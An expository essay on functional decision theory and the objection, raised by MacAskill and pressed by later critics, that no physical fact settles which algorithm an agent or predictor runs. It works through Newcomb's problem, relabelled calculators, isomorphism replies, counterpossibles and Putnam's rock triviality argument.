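# Which algorithm does an agent run? The indeterminacy objection to functional decision theory

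## What does functional decision theory ask, and where do algorithms come in?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. It holds that an agent should think of her choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that would have the best results if it were produced everywhere that function is computed, in her own head or elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares set the theory out at length in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Both belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that had announced FDT earlier that year in *New paper* (2017) as its proposal for a general-purpose decision theory.

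FDT tells an agent to choose the output of the function she computes, so it needs there to be facts about which function that is and which other brains, machines and simulations compute it. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that no such facts exist. How much this objection damages FDT depends on where the theory uses those facts, which we can see by looking at the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares built it to solve.

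### Newcomb's problem, the copy and the lesion

Decision theorists mostly agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each act open to her, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it, adds up the results, and takes the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand that probability. An agent will perform only one of the acts she considers. To evaluate the others, she has to imagine a world in which she does something she will not in fact do, and it is unclear what else in that world should be different.

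Newcomb's problem shows the disagreement clearly. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take two boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already left when the agent chooses.

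According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should pick the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. Whether or not it contains the million, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so a CDT agent two-boxes. A good predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the CDT agent typically gets only $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that an agent should pick the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent would be very glad to learn that she had taken only box B, since people who do so nearly always find a million dollars. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B and usually gets the million.

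In a second problem, the agent faces a copy of herself instead of a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin, in which the two cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. A CDT agent defects, because her act has no effect on her twin and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin does the same, so each receives $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will cooperate too. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

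So far EDT looks like the better guide, but the usual objection to it is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its bearers a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because refraining cannot remove a lesion. Most people agree with CDT here, including some who one-box in Newcomb's problem. FDT is an attempt to find a single rule that recommends both smoking in this case and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

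### The decision function and subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares start from what they see as a difference between a predictor and a lesion. The predictor has a model of the agent and reasons about what she will choose, while the lesion does not. So the prediction depends, in a sense, on the agent's choice, even though the choice comes later and does not cause it. The lesion does not depend on her choice in any similar sense.

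Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent as implementing a *decision function*, a fixed mapping from situations to choices. She asks what would follow if this function gave one output or another. In the twin dilemma, she reasons roughly that she and her twin are going through the same course of thought, so if it ends in cooperation they both get a million, and if it ends in defection they both get a thousand. She therefore cooperates. The EDT agent also cooperates, but the FDT agent does so because she and her twin compute the same function. A mere correlation between them would not have persuaded her.

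She relies on a relation called *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. Their example is two calculators, possibly of quite different designs, computing 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure of seeing 7336 on the other, even though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the match doesn't depend on a common cause, such as the shared history of calculators on Earth, because humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and their calculators would still agree.

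Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's result would have written something else if the result had been different. Coincidence does not count, so if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the color of one does not depend on the color of the other. Buying a green calculator for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

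This way of thinking faces a problem separate from the objection about implementation. A function that returns "one-box" on some input does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the problem in symbols: the agent asks what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c*, when *f*(*x*) = *b* and could not have been otherwise. A conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible is a *counterpossible*, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Even a perfect account would leave the objection about implementation unanswered, because it would describe how the world would differ if a function had a different output, given that certain objects compute the function, without determining which objects those are.

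### The formula, worked through

Written as formulas, the three theories differ in a single place. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *x* what the agent has observed, *P* her probabilities, and *G* a graph whose arrows record what depends on what. Then:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{Obs}=x,\ \mathrm{Act}=a\big)$$

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

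$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

"Argmax" picks out the act *a* that makes the expectation after it largest. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To do(*X* = *v*) is to set the variable *X* to *v*, follow the arrows out of *X*, recompute everything they lead to, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The EDT agent conditions on her act instead of intervening in this way, which keeps every correlation in the model. The CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while the FDT agent sets a variable for the output of her decision function. The underlining marks that output as a variable in her model of the world, one she can set without yet knowing its true value.

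In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent's graph has no arrow from her act to box B, so the probability that the box is full stays at *p* whichever act she imagines. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is always $1,000 more.

The FDT agent's graph has a node for her decision function, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. A third arrow runs from the prediction to box B. If she sets the function's output to "one-box", she one-boxes and, through the prediction, the probability of a full box becomes 0.99. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she sets the output to "two-box", she two-boxes and the probability of a full box becomes 0.01. The expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The function therefore returns "one-box". EDT gives the same two figures here, since conditioning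 on the act also moves the probability to 0.99 or 0.01.

If we remove the arrow from the function to the prediction, the probability of a full box no longer depends on the function's output. FDT then agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes, which comes out $1,000 ahead of taking one. With the arrow in place, one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead, and with these payoffs it would still be better at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. The formula is the same in both cases, so FDT's recommendation depends on whether the arrow belongs in the graph, which in turn depends on what the predictor's brain or computer is computing.

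### Where the theory needs a fact about implementation

A physical system *implements* an abstract computation when it carries out that computation. The worked example relies on facts about implementation at three points.

One arrow in the graph runs from the function to the agent's own act, and it belongs there only if she computes that function. Yudkowsky and Soares allow her to be unsure whether she does. In their treatment of the smoking lesion, she might be running the function of an agent who likes smoking or that of an agent who mildly dislikes it. The lesion determines which, and she cannot tell by introspection. Smoking has the higher expected value by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is her probability that she is running the smoking-lover's function. This is ordinary uncertainty about a question with a right answer, which a brain scan might reveal. The indeterminacy objection is that there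 is no right answer, and a probability like *p* does not obviously help with that.

Another is the arrow from the function to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor holds an accurate representation of the agent's function rather than literally implementing it, so the agent has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. The representation might be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present FDT to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and an earlier draft of that paper stretches the condition further. In the story behind the title, Death always finds his victims because he consults an appointment book, and he may know nothing about how they think. The draft claims that if the book is a reliable predictor, its entries still depend on the agent's decision procedure. So the theory needs an account of when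 a book, a brain or a computer represents a function, as well as of when something computes one.

The predictor's version of the agent can even matter more than the agent's own body. Suppose both boxes are transparent and she can see the million in box B. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. An FDT agent still takes only box B, because the predictor ran the same function on the sight of a full box before filling it. The expected value is about $990,000 if the function returns "one-box" for that input and about $11,000 if it returns "two-box". In the second case, only the predictor would probably have run the function on that input, since the agent herself would be looking at an empty box.

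The last point is which things depend on the decision function. An FDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem because nothing connects her decision function to the cancer, and she would refrain if something did. Levinstein and Soares's draft gives a test case. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The correlation between prediction and choice is then as strong as in the original problem, yet a blue-eyed FDT agent two-boxes, because an eye-colour check does not depend on her function. In a case called XOR Blackmail, an honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: her house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. An EDT agent pays, since paying is proof that her house has no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because whether the letter is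 sent depends on her function, but whether the house has termites does not. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a better case against EDT than the smoking lesion, which they call "badly confused".

An agent using functional decision theory needs to know where the arrows in its graph go. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, as Pearl's formula for CDT takes a causal graph as given. They admit that the parallel is imperfect, because Pearl has an account of how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has one for subjunctive dependence in general. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". Calling it a problem of discovery assumes that there are dependencies to discover. In a footnote they add that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and other logical objects. That is reasonable,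 but the theory still needs it to be true that, for example, the calculator in Paris is adding, whether or not numbers exist.

### Functions, algorithms and programs

A *function* is only a mapping from inputs to outputs. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method of computing it, and a *program* is one written form of an algorithm. For example, one function maps any whole number *n* to the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. When *n* is 100, one algorithm reaches 5050 by adding the numbers one at a time, which takes 99 additions. Another algorithm computes the same function by multiplying *n* by *n* + 1 and halving the result. A programmer could write either algorithm in many languages, and each text would be a different program. A laptop, an abacus or a person's brain could then implement any of them.

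The distinctions matter because they determine how many twins an FDT agent has. If subjunctive dependence requires only the same function, Gauss and the plodder are linked. If it requires the same algorithm, they are not, and if it requires the same program, even two plodders might not be linked.

FDT is officially defined in terms of functions, but the papers that present it do not keep strictly to that definition. Yudkowsky and Soares gloss the decision function as "a collection of rules and methods" for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, which sounds much more like an algorithm, and elsewhere they refer to the agent's "decision procedure" and "the FDT algorithm". Levinstein and Soares write in their abstract that agents consider which output of their decision function would be best. In the body of the draft, however, they call agents "instantiations of a particular decision algorithm",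 include a variable called MyAlgorithm in the formula, and summarize their advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". They link one copy of an algorithm to another on the grounds that different instances of the same *function* cannot behave differently on the same input.

Some of this wording is loose and was later tightened. The earlier draft has the sentence "You have control over your algorithm". In another draft, the control is over the *output* of the algorithm, which is what the theory needs. An FDT agent does not choose which function to implement. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant theory in which she does, by imagining in turn that she implements each of a range of other functions, and they find that it gains nothing. The predictor has predicted the function she actually has, so she would still need to imagine that function behaving differently from the way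 it does.

The wavering between function and algorithm is harder to explain as loose wording, because FDT has a use for both. A predictor who takes shortcuts computes the agent's choice by a different method, and one-boxing against such a predictor makes sense only if method does not matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also insist that Newcomb's predictor responds to what people choose, not to how they choose it. Both points favour functions. But Yudkowsky and Soares also mention, for another purpose, a silly theory called "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Since "one-box" comes before "two-box", the alphabetical agent one-boxes, as the FDT agent does, and if the function covers only this problem, the two agents compute the same one. Yet it would be odd for the FDT agent to think that the alphabetical agent's choice depends on the FDT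 agent's deliberation. The match disappears if the function also covers other problems, so whether the two agents compute the same function depends on how much behaviour it covers. Requiring a shared algorithm instead would exclude the alphabetical agent, but it may also exclude the predictor who takes shortcuts. Levinstein and Soares's draft acknowledges that a full version of FDT will need a theory of similarity between algorithms, and leaves it to future work.

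### The "abstract computation" of timeless decision theory

FDT grew out of an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, timeless decision theory. His blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) sums it up as choosing as though "controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", along with all other instances and simulations of it. The definite article implies that there is only one such computation. In updateless decision theory, a close relative that goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent starts with access to her own source code, so the decision problem at least specifies which program she runs.

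Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses the way people handle uncertainty to argue for including abstract computations in causal graphs. In his example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor but has not worked out the product. She knows only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each an even chance. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once she knows the full starting state of both machines, her remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of her remaining uncertainty about the other. The chance that both will show 669,186 would then be 25%, but any sensible person would put it at 50%. To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node to the graph for the unknown result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. He defends the node on the ground that a graph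 containing it gives good predictions, and disclaims any belief in a Platonic realm where the result exists.

He then treats a person, Andy, in the same way. Andy is an uploaded human, so his mind runs on a computer and others can copy it exactly. The experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill box B according to what the copy does. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses. The graph has a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's. Andy should choose as if he were setting that node.

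The argument is persuasive about the calculators, but it assumes that inspecting them would satisfy the observer that both are "poised to implement the process of multiplication". She sees transistors and interprets them as multiplying, just as she interprets a pattern of lights as meaning 669,186, however easily she does so.

This reading is harder to apply to people. Yudkowsky uses "algorithm" for a template with blanks, such as "multiply by *X*", and "computation" for what results when every blank has a value, such as 678 × 987. Strictly, then, two people who reason alike about different situations perform different computations. But Yudkowsky relaxes this standard. A predictor might simulate Andy in rooms with walls of every colour except the real one, and if nearly all the simulated Andys one-box, she can ignore the wall colour. In another example, Mary and Norman each wonder whether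 to chew gum. Mary's reasoning ends in "Mary should chew gum" and Norman's in "Norman should chew gum". Yudkowsky holds that these are in a sense the same answer, because they are in a sense the same computation, which becomes clear when "I" replaces the names. He writes that the difference in inputs makes no difference to the output "on the appropriate level of abstraction". At a finer level the two outputs do differ, and an agent who stuck to that level would draw no arrow between Mary and Norman.

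## What is the objection that no fact settles which algorithm an agent runs?

Yudkowsky could count Mary and Norman as performing the same computation only by choosing a level of abstraction that ignores their names. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that nothing in the world makes such a choice right or wrong. His critique is an informal note, which he posted on the forum LessWrong because many people there took FDT seriously while academic decision theorists did not. He warns that it is "sloppier" than a philosophy paper, and the passage on indeterminacy is six paragraphs long, so a reader has to fill in some of the steps.

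Earlier in the note, MacAskill considers a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. An FDT agent would take both boxes, as she does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks most methods of prediction are like this, so an FDT agent would two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate the theory. Defenders of FDT can accept this objection, as several people who commented on the note did, because taking one box doesn't change an agent's nationality. Indeterminacy is harder to accept, because it affects even a predictor who runs a full simulation of the agent.

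### Two calculators, a simulation and the US economy

MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign land that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. He asks whether the two run the same algorithm.

If "−" means in that country what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then outputs the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. But perhaps people there write "−" in front of a result to show that it is positive, and leave the sign out when it is negative. Then both machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no fact beyond the two physical processes settles which description is right, because which algorithm each machine runs depends on how someone interprets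 the display.

Using the foreign calculator for longer would not settle which algorithm it runs. Suppose we enter 2 + 2, see −4, and then add 1. If the machine continues from the displayed number, it adds 1 to −4, gets −3 and shows 3. If it keeps the ordinary sum inside and changes only the display, it shows −5, which fits MacAskill's description. This test separates those two designs. But a machine that keeps the ordinary sum and shows it in reversed notation behaves exactly like one that keeps the ordinary sum and reports its negative.

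MacAskill then turns to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's computer is also just a physical process whose output someone has to interpret as a prediction. On one interpretation the computer has run the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent should one-box, but on another it has run a different algorithm, so she should two-box. MacAskill regards the choice of interpretation as arbitrary, so he concludes that FDT gives no determinate answer.

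A defender of FDT could try to supply the missing facts by adopting a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation. MacAskill expects this to cause the opposite problem, with a great many processes each counting as running a great many algorithms at once. This is because most such theories map physical states to computational states, and there can be many mappings for one process. Suppose the process underlying some part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, meaning that the two match exactly once someone relabels their states. To imagine her algorithm giving a different output, the agent would have to imagine the economy behaving differently too.

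This could change what she does. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoff from one-boxing is $979,000 higher than from two-boxing. Suppose her savings would be more than $979,000 lower in the economic state corresponding to "one-box" than in the state corresponding to "two-box". Under FDT, she should then two-box to protect her savings, even though her choice does not affect them.

### The argument in numbered steps

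Steps 1 to 4 of the argument conclude that FDT's advice is indeterminate, and steps 5 and 6 deal with the attempt to make it determinate.

1. FDT tells an agent to one-box only if the prediction depends on her decision function, which requires the predictor to run or represent the same algorithm as the agent.
2. A physical process runs a particular algorithm only relative to an interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
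3. Nothing about the process makes one interpretation correct, so the choice between them is arbitrary.
4. Therefore no fact settles whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT gives no determinate advice even when the predictor uses a simulation.
5. Almost every theory of computation that might supply the missing facts implies that very many processes run very many algorithms.
6. An FDT agent who accepts such a theory must treat every matching process as depending on her choice, including processes that are plainly irrelevant to it.

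According to the objection, unless someone finds a better account of implementation, either indeterminacy leaves FDT with no advice to give or accidental matches distort its advice. MacAskill says the problem would remain even if FDT required algorithms only to be similar. He says the best response would be to find a better account of implementation, and he thinks a version of FDT might overcome the problem with "very major work". He doubts the work is worth doing, because he thinks FDT would still sometimes recommend an option that the agent knows to be worse.

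Three different problems threaten FDT here, and solving one need not solve the others. The *labelling problem* is that a machine's outputs have no built-in meaning. It supports steps 2 and 3. The calculators illustrate only this problem, since by stipulation they differ only in the sign. The *problem of too many implementations* is that one process may match many algorithms, and many processes may match one. It supports step 5 and is best known from arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle.

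The *problem of grain* is how much two processes may differ and still run the same algorithm. It affects step 1, which uses the phrase "the same algorithm" without defining it. Heighn, who defended FDT against MacAskill in 2022, keeps to the official definition, which requires only that the function match. Someone answering the LessWrong question *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* also thought that a decision theory should recognise when two algorithms are functionally equivalent. Replacing "algorithm" with "function" makes step 1 less demanding but, as Heighn accepts, doesn't address steps 2 and 3, because adding is a different function from adding and then negating.

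### A simulation that prints the wrong word

One person who commented on MacAskill's critique agreed that FDT is indeterminate but rejected the calculators as an example. The commenter called them "clearly isomorphic" and thought that this was enough, whether or not anyone wants to call their algorithms the same. Two functions *f* and *g* are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one relabelling *α* of the inputs and a one-to-one relabelling *β* of the outputs such that, for every input *x*,

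$$g(\alpha(x)) = \beta(f(x))$$

For the calculators, *α* leaves the inputs unchanged and *β* reverses the sign. In the commenter's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent outputs "one-box" and her simulation outputs the same thing in French. The difference in language gives her no reason to treat the simulation as unrelated to her.

We can test this reply on a harder case. Suppose the predictor's simulation behaves as the agent does 99% of the time, but its programmer has swapped the labels, so it prints TWO when the simulated agent takes one box and ONE when she takes both. What an FDT agent should do then depends on how the predictor responds to the printout.

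| Labels | Predictor fills box B if she reads | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ONE | $990,000 | $11,000 | one-boxes |
| Swapped | TWO | $990,000 | $11,000 | one-boxes |
| Swapped | ONE | $10,000 | $991,000 | two-boxes |

If the predictor knows about the swap and fills the box when she reads TWO, nothing changes. If she doesn't know and fills it when she reads ONE, one-boxers nearly always find it empty. One-boxing is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $991,000. The FDT agent two-boxes, but only because two-boxers are now the ones who usually get the million. This is also no longer Newcomb's problem, since the predictor is wrong 99% of the time.

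MacAskill needs a case in which reinterpretation alone changes FDT's advice while every physical fact stays the same. Suppose the predictor fills the box on reading TWO, and someone interprets TWO as "two-box". On that interpretation, the simulation computes the opposite of the agent's function. If FDT allows an arrow only where two systems compute the same function, the arrow disappears and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

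But an FDT agent has no reason to be so strict, since she can put the swap in her graph. If her function returns "one-box", the simulation returns the opposite, the printout reads TWO, and the predictor fills the box. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000 again. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "compute the same function" is too narrow for this case, but a small change fixes it, which is to let the arrow stand for any known, fixed relation between the two outputs, even if the outputs differ. This seems to solve the labelling problem wherever something physical responds to the output, as the predictor does when she fills the box.

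However, the repair relies on relabelling, and unrestricted relabelling makes very different functions count as the same. In Newcomb's problem alone, a function that returns "one-box" is isomorphic to one that returns "two-box", because swapping the labels turns one into the other. A committed one-boxer and a committed two-boxer would therefore count as twins. Adding more situations only partly solves this. There are 1,024 functions that give one of two answers in each of ten situations. If we can relabel both the situations and the answers, these functions fall into only six classes, distinguished by how evenly the answers split, from 10–0 to 5–5.

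So something has to limit which relabellings count. The commenter proposes using the interpretation that matters for the problem at hand. The agent and her simulation differ in weight and power consumption, but neither matters in Newcomb's problem. A 2026 post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, bases a version of FDT on matches that the agent can exploit.

### Does the foreign calculator use the ordinary one's function?

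Heighn defends FDT without appealing to isomorphism. In Heighn's view, what a calculator computes cannot depend on how people interpret its output, because different people can interpret it differently. The two machines therefore compute different functions, since one outputs "4" for "2 + 2" and the other outputs "−4". But Heighn argues that the foreign calculator needs the real answer to 2 + 2 to output −4, so it uses the ordinary calculator's function as a subfunction. Both machines would then subjunctively depend on that subfunction.

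A commenter asked why we should not say the reverse, that the ordinary calculator must first compute −4 and then drop the minus sign to show 4. Another commenter replied that the direction does not matter, because subjunctive dependence means only that, given the same inputs, the two outputs are not independent of each other across possible worlds.

The question about direction is fair, and the reply to it concedes too much. Each calculator's function is the negative of the other's, so mathematically either could be the subfunction. More generally, if a function never gives the same output for two different inputs, any other function on those inputs can be written as that function followed by a further operation. So we can't tell from inputs and outputs alone which function a machine uses on the way to its answer.

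If the foreign calculator uses addition, this must be a fact about its insides, which might contain an adding circuit followed by a circuit that changes the sign. There may well be such a fact, but it concerns the machine's algorithm, and Heighn began by setting algorithms aside in favour of functions. Someone would also have to explain why the voltages between the two circuits stand for 4 and not −4. The alternative is to drop direction and require only that the outputs not be independent, but FDT would then include correlations it was designed to ignore. This is one source of the charge that FDT collapses into EDT.

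### Too strict or too loose

FDT therefore needs a standard for when two processes match, and that standard can be too strict or too loose. If it requires the same steps and the same labelled outputs, a simulation that skips a few steps or prints its answer in French fails. The agent then draws no arrow from her function to the prediction, and she two-boxes against a predictor who has simulated her in detail. If the standard allows any relabelling and any way of grouping physical states, the simulation passes, but part of the US economy may pass too, and the two-boxer counts as the one-boxer's twin.

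Abram Demski, who defends FDT, agrees in his replies under MacAskill's critique that a successful account must not imply that very many processes run very many algorithms. He calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also suggests that facts about what would follow from a different output might be subjective, just as Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective. He admits that less indeterminacy would still be better.

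The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a standard can be loose about some things and strict about others. Two simulations of one brain could print their results in different languages but match in billions of intermediate steps and in what they would have done with other inputs. A standard that ignored the language but required the other matches would admit both simulations. Part of an economy would be much less likely to meet that standard by accident than to have two states that someone can label "one-box" and "two-box".

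MacAskill says only that the economy might have "just happened" to match, and gives no reason to think it does. He cites no references for his claim about almost all theories of computation. The calculators do not support that claim, since they illustrate only the labelling problem. Step 5 is therefore the part of the argument that most needs a defence, and it is a technical claim that we can check against particular theories of implementation.

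### The restatement of June 2026

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the objection. MacAskill had put indeterminacy fourth among his complaints, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks the biggest problem with FDT is that it is "devoid of genuine content". Bentham's Bulldog quotes MacAskill on the calculators and the economy and adds little about either, but presses the problem of grain much harder than MacAskill did.

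A predictor will hardly ever run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. Suppose the predictor runs a different algorithm that reliably predicts the agent's choice, and the agent will one-box. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is clearly no fact about whether the predictor's algorithm would have returned "two-box" if the agent's had, and that FDT therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do whenever the simulation is inexact.

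An FDT agent might use probabilities instead, asking how likely the other algorithm is to return "two-box" if hers does. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a new version of the smoking lesion. The lesion is now harmless, but an algorithm checks whether a person has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Smoking is then evidence about what another algorithm has done, so the agent does not smoke, which is the verdict FDT was meant to avoid. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that is not based on the correlation between their outputs and that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious that no single measure is the right one.

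That may be true, but FDT could still have content. If a simulation differs from the agent only in a few details that never affect the choice, any sensible measure will count it as similar, so FDT can recommend one-boxing without deciding which measure is correct. The objection is much stronger when sensible measures give different results, as they might for the agent's brother or for two successive versions of a language model, both of which the post mentions.

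Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until the game began, and who in fact defects. If she defects too, they have run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they have run different algorithms, so she should have defected. She need not know what the other person did, because the question is which act she has most objective reason to choose.

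The paradox arises only if the agent's final choice helps determine whether the two algorithms are the same. Suppose instead that internal organisation determines this before either agent chooses. If the duplicates then choose differently, the cause must be a difference in their inputs or some chance event, and cooperating does not change which algorithm the agent was running. The paradox is harder to dismiss if FDT is about functions, because a function is defined partly by its output in this dilemma. Two agents who choose differently on the same input therefore cannot be computing the same function. This gives defenders of FDT a reason to care about internal steps, even though the official definition leaves them out.

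### Counterpossibles are a separate problem

The post's question about the inexact predictor combines two difficulties. One is whether her algorithm is close enough to the agent's to count as the same algorithm. The other is the problem of counterpossibles, which would remain even if everyone agreed on which algorithm each of them implements. Suppose two identical chips run the same program, every theory of computation agrees that they compute the same function *f*, and *f* returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate two-boxing, an agent running on one of the chips must still suppose something impossible, that *f* returns "two-box".

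The philosopher Alexander Kocurek thinks that FDT can often avoid this difficulty. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* distinguishes two readings of "my decision algorithm returns two-box". On the first, "my decision algorithm" refers to the particular function that the agent actually uses, so the supposition is impossible if that function returns "one-box". On the second, it refers, in each possible world, to whichever algorithm she uses in that world. The supposition is then ordinary, because she might have used a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that, on this second reading, FDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

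The two readings agree only if the agent is certain that she would still be using her actual function, even supposing it returned something else. Kocurek thinks few people are certain of this, since most of us lack that kind of access to how we decide. A person might become certain through years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might be certain from the start, and Kocurek thinks counterpossibles are manageable for such agents. The agent can imagine that the words in the supposition mean something slightly different, so that the supposition comes out true, and then work out what else would be true. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, so Kocurek does not consider the problem fully solved.

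None of this answers MacAskill's objection, and the second reading may strengthen it. That reading avoids counterpossibles by letting the agent's algorithm vary across possible worlds, so it requires a fact about which algorithm she runs in every world she considers.

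## Does every physical object run every algorithm?

MacAskill said that on almost any theory of computation, a great many processes would be running a great many algorithms at once, but he didn't give an argument for this. Putnam gave one in 1988, and Searle gave another in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). Philosophers call these *triviality arguments* because if almost every physical system implements almost every computation, knowing that a brain implements a particular one gives us almost no information about it.

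Both arguments start from the simplest account of implementation. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the physical transitions match the computational ones. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes the account as attractive at first sight because it relies only on structure-preserving maps, which are already well understood. The account also doesn't mention minds or purposes, so whether a calculator is adding would be a fact about the calculator.

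### Putnam's rock

Putnam once held that having a mind means implementing the right computation. He argued against this view in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, where he presented as a theorem the claim that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the proof and then criticises it.

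Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA. The physical system can be anything, and here it is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The proof has four steps.

1. Consider the rock's complete physical state, down to the last particle, at every moment of the seven minutes.
2. Cut the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇.
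3. Join some of these sets with "or". The rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

| Minute starting | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of complete states | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Grouped state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
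| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through the states ABABABA, and we could just as easily have matched it to another automaton. To get ABCABCA, we would group *s*₁ with *s*₄ and *s*₇, *s*₂ with *s*₅, and *s*₃ with *s*₆.

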